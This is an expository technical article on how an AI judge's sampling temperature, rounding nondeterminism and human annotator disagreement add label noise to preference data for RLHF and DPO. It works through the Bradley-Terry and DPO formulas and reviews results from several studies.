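# Noisy AI judges in preference data: how the judge's sampling temperature affects what preference-based training learns

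## How a judge's verdicts become training data

A language model first learns to predict text and then, usually, to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Neither step teaches the model much about which of two passable answers a reader would prefer. Preference-based training adds this information. A judge compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. The judge may be a person but is often another language model, partly because it costs less. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that one comparison costs about 6 US cents with GPT-4 and 67 cents with a human annotator.

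Unlike an answer key, an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. The underlying model scores every possible next word, and the software then draws one at random, favoring words with higher scores. Temperature is the number that divides the scores before the draw. When it is near zero, the judge almost always gives the top-scoring verdict. At higher temperatures, the judge may pick one answer on one run and the other on the next, and some pairs reach training with the wrong answer marked as preferred. How much harm these pairs do depends on how the verdicts are processed afterward.

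### One prompt through the pipeline

Lee and colleagues give an example in which a judge compares two summaries of a Reddit post. The post's author has adopted two kittens, found that they carry a parasite, and wants to know whether the agency owes a refund. The first summary mentions a diagnosis of Giardia and the agency's disclaimer about vet bills. The second is shorter and mentions only a parasite and a possible reimbursement. The judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, receives instructions, the post and both summaries, writes out its reasons, and then gives the number of the better summary. At temperature 0, the judge argued for the first summary. At temperature 1, it argued for the second and credited it with the Giardia diagnosis, which appears only in the first.

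The stored record of each verdict contains a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. It leaves out the judge's reasons and, in most formats, how close the decision was.

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to write eight answers to each of 32 prompts. The researchers formed 382 pairs of answers of similar length and had an AI judge compare each pair twice. They kept only the 307 pairs for which the judge chose the same answer both times, with 240 for training and 67 for testing. Nobody reviewed the judge's labels before training. The first training round used 89 of the pairs and took four and a half minutes of GPU time.

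A bad label can go unnoticed in such a file. *RE-PO* (2025), a proposal for training on unreliable labels, reproduces a stored pair whose prompt required only a number from 1 to 14. The chosen answer began with the correct number, 13, but continued with a long string of extra problems and solutions, many of them wrong. Standard training would push a model towards that answer as strongly as towards any other chosen answer.

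### Who judges, and where the labels go

Human annotators produced two datasets that recur in this research. OpenAI released one, with about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and Anthropic collected the other, with some 170,000 dialogues that each end in a pair of replies. A reward model can also act as judge. It is a network that scores one answer at a time, and the higher-scoring answer of a pair wins. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a sentiment classifier in this way. They had a model write four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, then used the classifier's scores to label all six pairs in each group.

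A prompted language model can act as a judge with only instructions and no training for the task. Developers record its judgments in different ways. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2", repeated the query with the summaries in the opposite order, and averaged the two results into a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4. Because they did not sample a verdict, temperature can affect the label only through the judge's written reasons. Many other pipelines keep only the winner, so random sampling does the most damage to their labels.

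The labels are then used in one of two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they are used to train a reward model. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way but uses AI labels instead of human ones. Lee and colleagues found that this can work. In their summarization test, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to the supervised baseline 71% of the time, and preferred the RLHF model to the same baseline 73% of the time, a difference within statistical error. They also tried having the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training instead of comparing pairs.

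Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. A wrong label therefore enters the language model's own loss, the quantity that training minimizes, whereas in RLHF it reaches the language model only through a reward model fitted to all the labels together. In DPO's online form, the model keeps writing new answers for the judge to label during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses one language model to label those pairs and a different one to evaluate the result, which is sensible because a judge tends to overlook errors that the trained model learned from its labels.

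### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

Standard reward-model training and DPO share an assumption about how verdicts arise, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank chess players and sports teams:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers y₁. The reward r is a hidden number for the quality of an answer, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If the first kitten summary has a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1, the model predicts that the judge prefers the first with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the gap between the rewards matters. A judge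 that follows the formula exactly will therefore prefer the lower-reward summary in about 27 of 100 draws when the gap is 1, and in about 5 of 100 when the gap is 3.

To fit a reward model, RLHF minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the stored pairs, where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The reinforcement-learning step then looks for the language model π that earns the highest average reward minus β times its divergence from a frozen reference model, usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known solution to that problem:

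$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward; Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z is practically impossible to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Subtraction is all that Bradley-Terry needs. Putting the result into the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss:

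$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad s(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over the N stored pairs, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives answer y to prompt x. The shift s(x, y) is how far training has moved the log-probability of y from its value in the reference model.

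Suppose the judge chose the first kitten summary. Before training, π_θ and π_ref are the same model, so both shifts are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. Some steps later, the log-probability of the chosen summary has risen from −42 to −40, and that of the rejected one has fallen from −40 to −43. The shifts are +2 and −3, a difference of 5. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the loss is now −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen summary had fallen by 2 and that of the rejected one by 7, because it depends only on the difference between the shifts.

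The gradient, which sets the next adjustment, weights each pair by the probability that the model's implied rewards currently give to the opposite of the label. For this pair, the weight is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the judge had chosen the other summary, it would be 0.62. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model orders against the label. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, because a cruder objective without it produced summaries that degenerated into one repeated word. But the weight is the same whether the model or the judge has the order wrong.

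### Three settings that share the name "temperature"

One experiment can contain three numbers that researchers call temperature. The first applies when a model writes the answers. It divides the scores for each possible next word, and higher values give more varied text. The second applies when the judge generates its verdict, or the reasoning that leads to it, and the third is β.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulate the judge in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. A reward model scores both answers, and a random draw picks the first answer with probability σ(reward gap/γ), where γ is the simulated judge temperature.

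| Setting | What a higher value does | Lee and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer temperature | makes the answers more varied | 0.9, during reinforcement learning | 0.7 |
| Judge temperature | makes verdicts less repeatable | 0, for the written reasons | γ = 0.9, for 20% wrong labels on summaries |
| β | holds the trained model closer to its reference | 0.05 | 0.5 |

β can be confused with the judge's sampling temperature because it divides the reward inside an exponential in the formula for the best model, where a temperature would appear. A comment in the code of Rafailov and colleagues calls it a temperature, and *FairJudge* (2026) still uses the term. But β does not affect how the judge samples its verdict. It sets how far the model must move to satisfy a given label. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a log-probability shift of 10 at β = 0.1 and 2 at β = 0.5.

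The answer temperature has a subtler effect, because it changes what the judge has to compare. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the correlation between human ratings and those of a LLaMA-3-8B judge was 0.17 for answers written at a low temperature, 0.37 at a medium one and 0.26 at a high one. A judge can therefore look better or worse even when its own settings stay the same. "Temperature" also has a different meaning in calibration. *TUR-DPO* (2026) compared an AI judge with 200 human-labelled examples in each domain and fitted a "temperature" that rescales the judge's probabilities to match how often it is right. This temperature corrects the judge's stated confidence and involves no random sampling.

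Developers cannot always choose the judge's temperature. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) used the providers' default temperatures for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because the services through which it accessed them did not accept a temperature of 0. One of the twenty-five judges in *JudgeSense* (2026) rejected any explicit temperature setting.

### Noise rate, agreement, consistency and win rate

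The noise rate, or flip rate, ε, is the share of pairs whose label contradicts a reference label. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the reference, so with two possible verdicts and no ties it equals 1 − ε. Gao and colleagues put the usual noise rate in preference data at 20 to 40%. Lee and colleagues compute agreement after rounding each soft label to the response it favors, so a verdict of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1.

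Consistency is how often a judge repeats its own verdict on the same pair. It can be lower than agreement with the reference. A judge that picks the better answer with probability 0.73 on every independent draw agrees with the reference 73% of the time but gives the same verdict twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Consistency can also be far higher than agreement. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, even when that answer is worse. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency within a judge at temperature 1 and only 76% agreement between different judges, so at least some of the verdicts that judges repeat must be wrong. Some studies reverse the order of the answers between the two queries, so a low score in those studies may reflect a preference for the first position as well as chance.

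Win rate is the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers the trained model's answer to that of a stated comparison model. It depends heavily on the evaluator. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with those of a rival method, the DPO win rate was 47% with GPT-4 as evaluator, 54% after they added a request for concision to GPT-4's instructions, and 58% with human raters. Win rate also depends on how ties are counted. The speech-grounded Qwen3 model had 18 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties, which is 83% if a tie counts as half a win and 90% if ties are excluded.

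All of these measures compare the judge's verdicts with a reference that may itself be wrong. For consistency, the reference is only the judge's own earlier verdict. For agreement, it is usually a human label, and Lee and colleagues cite an agreement rate between human annotators of just 73 to 77% on the Reddit summaries. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where evaluators compared research ideas and could declare a tie, two humans gave the same verdict 44% of the time, a human and an AI judge about 64%, and the two AI judges 82%. An unreliable reference makes a good judge look poor. If a judge is right 90% of the time, the reference is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree 70% of the time. Errors that the judge and reference share raise measured agreement and make the judge look better than it is.

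In the kitten summaries example, Lee and colleagues rate the temperature-1 reasoning as worse than the temperature-0 reasoning because the judge attached the Giardia diagnosis to the wrong summary. But at temperature 0, the judge called the summary containing that diagnosis accurate, even though Lee and colleagues describe the diagnosis as a hallucination.

Gao and colleagues avoid this problem in simulation by treating the ordering of a large "gold" reward model as the truth and counting every departure from it as noise, which gives them exact control over ε. But they trained that model on the same kind of human comparisons, so a label that contradicts it may be the one a careful reader would have given.

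## How temperature changes an AI judge's verdicts

The scores that temperature divides are called logits. If the judge's whole answer is one letter, the verdict depends only on the logits of the permitted letters. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the probability of verdict i at temperature T as a softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities:

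$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

Here aᵢ is the logit of verdict i, and the sum runs over all permitted verdicts, for example "A", "B" and "tie". With only two verdicts whose logits differ by Δ, the one with the higher logit is sampled with probability σ(Δ/T) and the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)). Gao and colleagues' simulated judge follows the same formula, with the reward gap in place of Δ and γ in place of T.

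| Gap between logits (Δ) | Minority verdict at T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 26.9% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 41.7% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 6 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 11.9% |

How often the judge flips to its minority verdict depends only on the ratio Δ/T, which is why 26.9% appears four times. As the temperature rises, close pairs flip first, so temperature noise falls mainly on pairs that the judge can barely tell apart. At T = 0.1, the verdict flips in about one draw in four when the gap is 0.1, but in fewer than one in 20,000 when the gap is 1. At T = 1, a pair with a gap of 1 flips in about 27% of draws, while a pair with a gap of 6 flips only once in 400.

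Dividing the logits by the temperature T never changes their order, so the most common verdict over many draws is the same at every temperature. Li and colleagues infer that temperature mainly affects how repeatable the verdicts are and has little effect on average accuracy. Their inference holds for the most common verdict but less well for a single draw, which is what most pipelines store. As T rises, a single draw between two verdicts approaches a coin toss, and its accuracy falls towards 50% if the top-scoring verdict is usually right.

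### When the judge reasons before it answers

Many judges write out their reasons before the verdict, and the software samples every word of those reasons at the same temperature. The probability of a verdict v is then a sum over all the texts z that the judge might write first:

$$p_T(v) = \sum_z p_T(z)\; p_T(v \mid z)$$

When a judge writes an argument before its verdict, temperature can change which verdict is most likely. Near zero temperature, the judge almost always writes the same argument and gives the verdict that follows from it. At higher temperatures it writes other arguments more often, and together these may favor the other answer. Suppose that at T = 1 a judge has a 40% chance of writing an argument that always leads to verdict A, and a 30% chance each of writing two other arguments that always lead to B. If we treat the argument as a single random choice, the judge answers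 A in 90% of draws at T = 0.1, 47% at T = 0.5 and 40% at T = 1. The most likely verdict changes from A to B as the temperature rises, which cannot happen when the judge answers directly. Whether the higher temperature improves the verdict depends on which answer is better. If B is better, a majority vote over several draws at T = 1 would be right more often than a single draw at T = 0.1.

Examples from real judges do not show how often this happens. In the kitten example, the judge preferred different summaries at temperatures 0 and 1, but a single run at each setting cannot show that the most likely verdict changed. Li and colleagues print a judge's reasons for its verdicts on a question about the probability that two dice total at least 3, which is 35/36. Assistant A answered 1/3, while Assistant B listed the outcomes but concluded that the probability was 1. In the printed reasons, the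 judge ends by preferring B at T = 0.01, 2 and 3, with more detail at the higher temperatures. Li and colleagues call the T = 3 result a tie, which does not match those reasons.

They suggest that a judge at high temperature analyzes the answers more thoroughly and becomes indecisive as a result. Another of their examples looks more like misreading. Two assistants had to turn three reviews into ratings, and at T = 3 the judge credited Assistant A with correctly rating the first review 5. The judge's explanations at four lower temperatures had all noted that Assistant A rated that review 3.

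### Agreement and consistency from T = 0.01 to T = 3

Li and colleagues also ran a large controlled test with six temperatures (0.01, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3), ten random seeds per condition, and two main judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma-3-27B. Of the 500 questions, 350 came from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions for which humans have compared pairs of answers. The other 150 came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The MMLU-Pro questions had no human verdicts, so GPT-5.4, which was shown the correct answers, supplied the reference verdicts.

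The judges compared two answers, compared them with a reference answer available, or scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. Each method had two prompts, one for a direct verdict and one for reasons followed by a verdict. Li and colleagues measured consistency as the share of successive repeats that gave the same verdict. The table shows their results on MT-Bench for comparisons without a reference answer, at T = 0.01, 1 and 3 in that order.

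| Judge and prompt | Agreement with humans | Consistency | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, direct | 0.61, 0.62, 0.59 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.84 | 0%, 0%, 7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasons first | 0.59, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.94, 0.90, 0.66 | 4%, 6%, 37% |
| Gemma-3-27B, direct | 0.59, 0.59, 0.58 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.93 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, reasons first | 0.56, 0.56, 0.55 | 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 | 0%, 0%, 7% |

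Agreement rises only from 0.61 to 0.62 between T = 0.01 and T = 1, which is too small a change on 350 questions to count as an improvement. At T = 3, consistency drops sharply for Qwen3-Next and less for Gemma, and the drop is larger when the judge gives its reasons before its verdict.

An output is unusable when a program cannot read a verdict from it, usually because the judge broke the required JSON format. At T = 3, this happened to 37% of Qwen3-Next's outputs with reasons. The agreement of 0.53 at that temperature almost certainly excludes these outputs. If they counted as disagreements, 84% of the readable verdicts would have to match the humans' verdicts, compared with about 60% at low temperature. A developer who labelled data this way would lose over a third of the verdicts and get noisier labels from the rest. Other factors also cause unusable outputs, since 25% of Qwen3-Next's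 outputs with reasons on MMLU-Pro were already unusable at T = 0.01.

Li and colleagues probably saw fewer flips than the softmax alone would predict because they set top-p to 0.95, which meant the software sampled only from the most probable words that together reach 95%. When the judge chooses between two verdicts, one with a probability below 5% is therefore never sampled. At T = 1, this removes every flip on pairs with a gap above 2.9. Judges that sample from the full distribution should flip somewhat more often.

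Li and colleagues then added a third judge, Qwen3-30B, and estimated the causal effect of a high temperature, defined as 1.5 or more. Their estimator combines a model that predicts the outcome with a model that predicts which runs had the high temperature. In plain comparisons, high temperature lowered consistency by 0.10 and raised the share of unusable outputs by 0.06. Agreement fell by 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero. With separate scoring, consistency fell more, by 0.16. When the prompt had the judge give reasons first, high temperature reduced agreement by 0.029 and raised the share of unusable outputs by 0.086. Without reasons first, the changes were 0.006 and 0.013.

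The word "causal" adds less here than it might seem to, because Li and colleagues set the temperature themselves and ran every combination of conditions. A simple difference between averages would already measure the temperature's effect. The estimates are also of limited use to a developer choosing between temperatures of 0 and 1, because both fall below the 1.5 cut-off and count as low.

A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to become more consistent as temperature rose. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because its verdicts were close to random guesses. Their formula for consistency may also explain the rise, because it does not exclude unusable outputs. If two unusable outputs in a row count as a match, a judge can appear more consistent as more of its outputs are unusable.

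### Why agreement falls less than consistency

Call the verdict that a judge gives most often on a pair its usual verdict, and suppose that it matches the reference with probability a. A single draw departs from the usual verdict with probability f, whether or not the usual verdict is right. The draw matches the reference if the judge keeps to a right verdict or departs from a wrong one:

$$\text{agreement} = a(1-f) + (1-a)f = a - f(2a-1)$$

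Temperature therefore costs f(2a − 1) in agreement and not the full f, because some flips correct errors.

In Qwen3-Next's direct comparisons at T = 3, the usual verdict is right on a share a = 0.61 of pairs. Consistency was 0.84, so successive draws differed 16% of the time. If all pairs were equally close, two draws would differ with probability 2f(1 − f), where f is the chance that a draw flips the usual verdict. This gives f = 0.09. Out of 1,000 pairs, flips would make 55 of the 610 right verdicts wrong and 35 of the 390 wrong verdicts right, so agreement would fall from 61% to 59%, as Li and colleagues observed. If all the flips came instead from pairs on which both verdicts were equally likely, f would average 0.16 across all pairs and agreement would fall by 3.5 points.

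The formula implies that more accurate judges can lose more agreement as temperature rises, and Li and colleagues' results for separately scored MMLU-Pro answers, with the direct prompt, support this. Between T = 0.01 and T = 3, Gemma's consistency fell from 0.98 to 0.66, but its agreement fell only from 0.56 to 0.53. Qwen3-Next's consistency fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72, but its agreement fell more, from 0.70 to 0.60. The formula predicts that agreement will fall by 3 to 4 percentage points for Gemma and 7 to 11 for Qwen3-Next.

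An unreliable reference makes a judge's loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. If the reference is right with probability r and its errors are independent of the judge's, the measured drop in agreement is the true drop in accuracy multiplied by 2r − 1. In the earlier example, the judge is right 90% of the time and the reference 75% of the time. If the judge flips its verdict on 10% of draws, its accuracy falls by 8 points, but its agreement with the reference falls by only 4. Steady agreement as temperature rises is therefore weak evidence that the labels stay equally good.

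The calculation makes three simplifications:

- **Ties:** With three possible verdicts, a flip away from a wrong verdict may land on another wrong one. If only half of these flips reach the right verdict, the loss in the worked case rises from 2.0 to 3.7 points.
- **Unusable outputs:** The formula assumes that every draw yields a verdict.
- **Unequal pairs:** Flips are most common on close pairs, where the usual verdict may also be less reliable. If it is right on only 52% of the pairs that flip, the loss in the worked case shrinks to 0.4 points.

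### Why studies differ on the size of the effect

Studies that track only average agreement tend to find that temperature has almost no effect. In *AgentJudgeBench*, judges graded plans for using software tools, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, and researchers compared these grades with a rule-based program's. When Qwen3-32B was the judge and could see the correct plan, agreement on plans of medium difficulty was 93.5% at T = 0.3, 93.4% at T = 0.7 and 92.9% at T = 1. No condition varied by more than 0.6 points. A second judge, GPT-OSS-120B, varied by at most 0.25 points. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that agreement between humans and two AI judges, a Llama and a Gemini model, barely changed between T = 0.1 and T = 1.

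Flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the judge could vary from run to run by more than the 0.6 points that *AgentJudgeBench* treats as an upper bound. The researchers did not repeat individual verdicts to check. But the judge probably flipped rarely on these plans, because when the match is as high as 93%, few flips can correct errors and so offset the flips that introduce them. The instructions help explain why flips would be rare, since they ask for a grade of 1 unless the plan contains a clear structural violation, which leaves few close calls.

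*The Coin Flip Judge?* deliberately uses close calls, with 29 pairs of strong answers for which the judges' separate scores average 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. At T = 1, with 50 trials per pair, GPT-4o-mini departed from its majority verdict in 13.3% of trials and GPT-4.1-mini in 13.9%. On Li and colleagues' measure, GPT-4o-mini's consistency works out to about 0.82, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for their two judges at the same temperature with the direct prompt.

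As expected from the softmax, the flips are concentrated in a minority of pairs. Each judge's eight least stable pairs, out of 29, account for about three quarters of its flips, and the median flip rate is 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Only two pairs are among the worst eight for both judges, about as many as expected by chance. A pair that is a close call for one judge can be clear-cut for another, so developers cannot identify the unstable labels from the answers alone.

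At T = 0, with ten trials per pair, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison with T = 1. Ten trials understate instability, because the majority verdict is whichever one came up more often. A fair coin would show an average flip rate of 38% over ten trials and 44% over fifty. The experiment also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some flips may come from a preference for one position. The broad pattern still agrees with earlier studies, which, according to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at T = 0 and as little as 70% of the time at T = 1.

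Judges that give scores show the same uneven noise. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge rated answers from −10 (extreme rejection of the user's view) to +10 (extreme flattery). The judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at T = 0, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. The median standard deviation at T = 0.5 was zero, so at least half of the answers received the same score all five times, while the scores for some of the others varied widely.

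The correlation between the average scores and the intended level of flattery stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures. This was an easy test because Bohacek and colleagues averaged the five scores and drew the answers from three widely separated levels, whose mean scores in a larger sample were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5. A pipeline that labels a pair from one score per answer does not average out the variation between scores. If each score is normally distributed around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, the judge puts two answers in the wrong order in about 2% of draws when their means are 3 points apart, and in 36% when they are half a point apart. This may be one reason why separate scoring lost more consistency than direct comparison in Li and colleagues' experiment.

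### What remains random at temperature zero

At T = 0, the software uses greedy decoding, which takes the top-scoring word at every step instead of drawing one at random. The judge still repeats its systematic errors, and its verdict can still change between runs because the logits can vary slightly.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, emphasizes that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for any given batch. But the other requests in the batch, which the user cannot see, change from run to run. If two words have nearly equal logits, a difference in the last digits can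 change which one has the higher logit.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with one prompt and the model Qwen3-8B. When the researchers ran eight copies of the prompt together, the output differed from the output of the prompt run alone, starting at the 58th token (a word or part of a word). Batches of 32 and 128 copies, and a batch that mixed the prompt with others, all produced the same output as the prompt run alone. A test of one prompt can't establish how common the effect is.

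*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Results varied between these combinations even under greedy decoding, and they varied more for models that reason at length. Runs diverged where the two most probable words had nearly equal probabilities. Replacing 16-bit numbers with more precise 32-bit ones almost eliminated the variation, but developers who use a commercial judge usually cannot choose the precision.

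If a judge answers directly, rounding can change its verdict only when the logits of two verdicts are almost identical. These pairs are a small subset of those that sampling would flip anyway. Rounding is more likely to affect a judge that reasons first, because it can change any word of the argument and every later word depends on the ones before it, so the argument may end in a different verdict. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists AI judging among the practices in which people wrongly assume that greedy decoding is reproducible.

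It is unclear how many flips in real labelling runs come from rounding. *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes the flips that remain at T = 0 to numerical effects of this kind, but position bias could also cause some of them. GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one pair, and a perfectly repeatable judge would have the same rate if it always chose the same position while the order of the answers changed. Li and colleagues did not study position effects. At T = 0.01, they found that Qwen3-Next's consistency was 0.98 with the direct prompt and 0.94 with reasons first. Sampling at that temperature can flip only choices with a gap of a few hundredths, so rounding may well explain part of the remaining inconsistency. Unusable outputs, which made up 4% of those with reasons, may well explain part of it too.

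## Human inconsistency, weak judges and repeated errors

Sampling temperature accounts for only some of the labels that contradict a reference. Human judges also contradict one another, and an AI judge at temperature zero can make the same mistake on every run. Gao and colleagues collected published noise rates for three kinds of judge.

| Judge | Data | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
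| Prompted AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| | Anthropic dialogues | about 28–30% |
| | Meta's helpfulness and safety comparisons | about 41% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
| | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| | WebGPT | 35% |
| | Meta's helpfulness and safety comparisons | 36–37% |

The rates seem to depend on the data at least as much as on the kind of judge. AI judges and reward models do about equally well on the Reddit summaries, and both do much worse on Meta's comparisons.

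### How much of the human noise is error

The 19–37% noise range that Gao and colleagues cite measures how often people disagreed with each other. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers. Two people judging the same pair of answers agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, and 63% of the time when ties also counted as verdicts, which leaves disagreement rates of 19% and 37%. Gao and colleagues instead attribute these figures to crowd workers whose preferences contradict a ground truth.

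When two people pick different winners, only one of them can be wrong. If each errs independently at the same rate, a 19% disagreement rate implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time. The 37% disagreement rate is even further from a flip rate because, going by the vote counts, roughly two thirds of those disagreements are between a tie and a winner, and most preference data has no ties.

GPT-4's 15% has a similar problem. It excludes ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were swapped, so the figure leaves out many of the pairs on which GPT-4 was least reliable. Gao and colleagues list the equivalent figure for Chatbot Arena as 22%, but it is 13% in Zheng and colleagues' table.

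People sometimes disagree with an AI judge because they overlooked something. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues gave the person GPT-4's explanation. People found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, although a fluent explanation may also persuade people who were right.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels in two datasets that had several annotators per pair. On 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, annotators preferred different answers, and their preferences were more than slight. In one case, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators can disagree about such a pair without being mistaken.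 Among the disagreements that the researchers classified by hand in the two datasets, differences over length contributed to 38% and 44%, while outright errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. These shares are rough, since the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn if it knows who gave each label. Most preference datasets pool their annotators, so a person who always prefers short answers and one who always prefers long ones produce contradictory labels that look like random flips, even though both people are consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator of human feedback, models the two sources separately, using 13 simulated annotators to represent differences between people and reversing 25% of the labels to represent each person's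 own inconsistency.

### Five models of a noisy human

The usual models of an unreliable human judge come from *B-Pref*, by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), a benchmark in which simulated robots learn from comparisons of short clips of their movements. A program with access to the true reward for every step replaces the human judge. In its perfect form, it always picks the clip with the higher total reward. The researchers then make it less reliable in five ways, one at a time.

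| Model | What the simulated human does | Nearest equivalent in an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choice with a temperature | usually picks the better clip, but less reliably when the rewards are close | sampling the verdict above temperature zero |
| Random mistakes | reverses 10% of verdicts, however clear the choice | a software fault that swaps labels at random |
| Short-sightedness | gives more weight to the end of the clip | overlooking the early part of a long answer |
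| Skipped comparisons | gives no label if both clips are poor | declining to choose between two bad answers |
| Ties | calls the clips equal if their rewards are close | a "tie" verdict or two equal scores |

One formula covers both temperature and short-sightedness:

$$p(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{H} d^{\,H-t}\,\big(r_{1,t} - r_{2,t}\big)\right)$$

Each clip has H steps, and r₁,ₜ and r₂,ₜ are the two clips' rewards at step t. The discount d is 1 for a human who weighs all steps equally. At d = 0.9, the benchmark's short-sighted setting, a step ten places before the end counts 35% as much as the last one. Lee, Smith and colleagues write β for 1/T and γ for d, so neither symbol means what it does in DPO or in the work of Gao and colleagues.

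An AI judge that answers directly and is sampled at a temperature above zero behaves like the model with a temperature. With d = 1, the formula is the same two-verdict softmax, so errors are common when the two clips are close in quality and rare when they are far apart. In the random-mistake model, errors are equally common in both cases. Temperature is therefore an unlikely cause if a judge is often wrong on clear-cut pairs.

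But as the temperature approaches zero, the simulated human stops making errors, because its choices depend on the true rewards, while an AI judge only converges on its most likely verdict, which may be wrong.

In the robot experiments, training often went badly when the simulated human gave wrong labels, whether because of temperature or random mistakes. Ties and skipped comparisons did less harm. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, they gave better results than a perfect judge that had to pick a winner every time.

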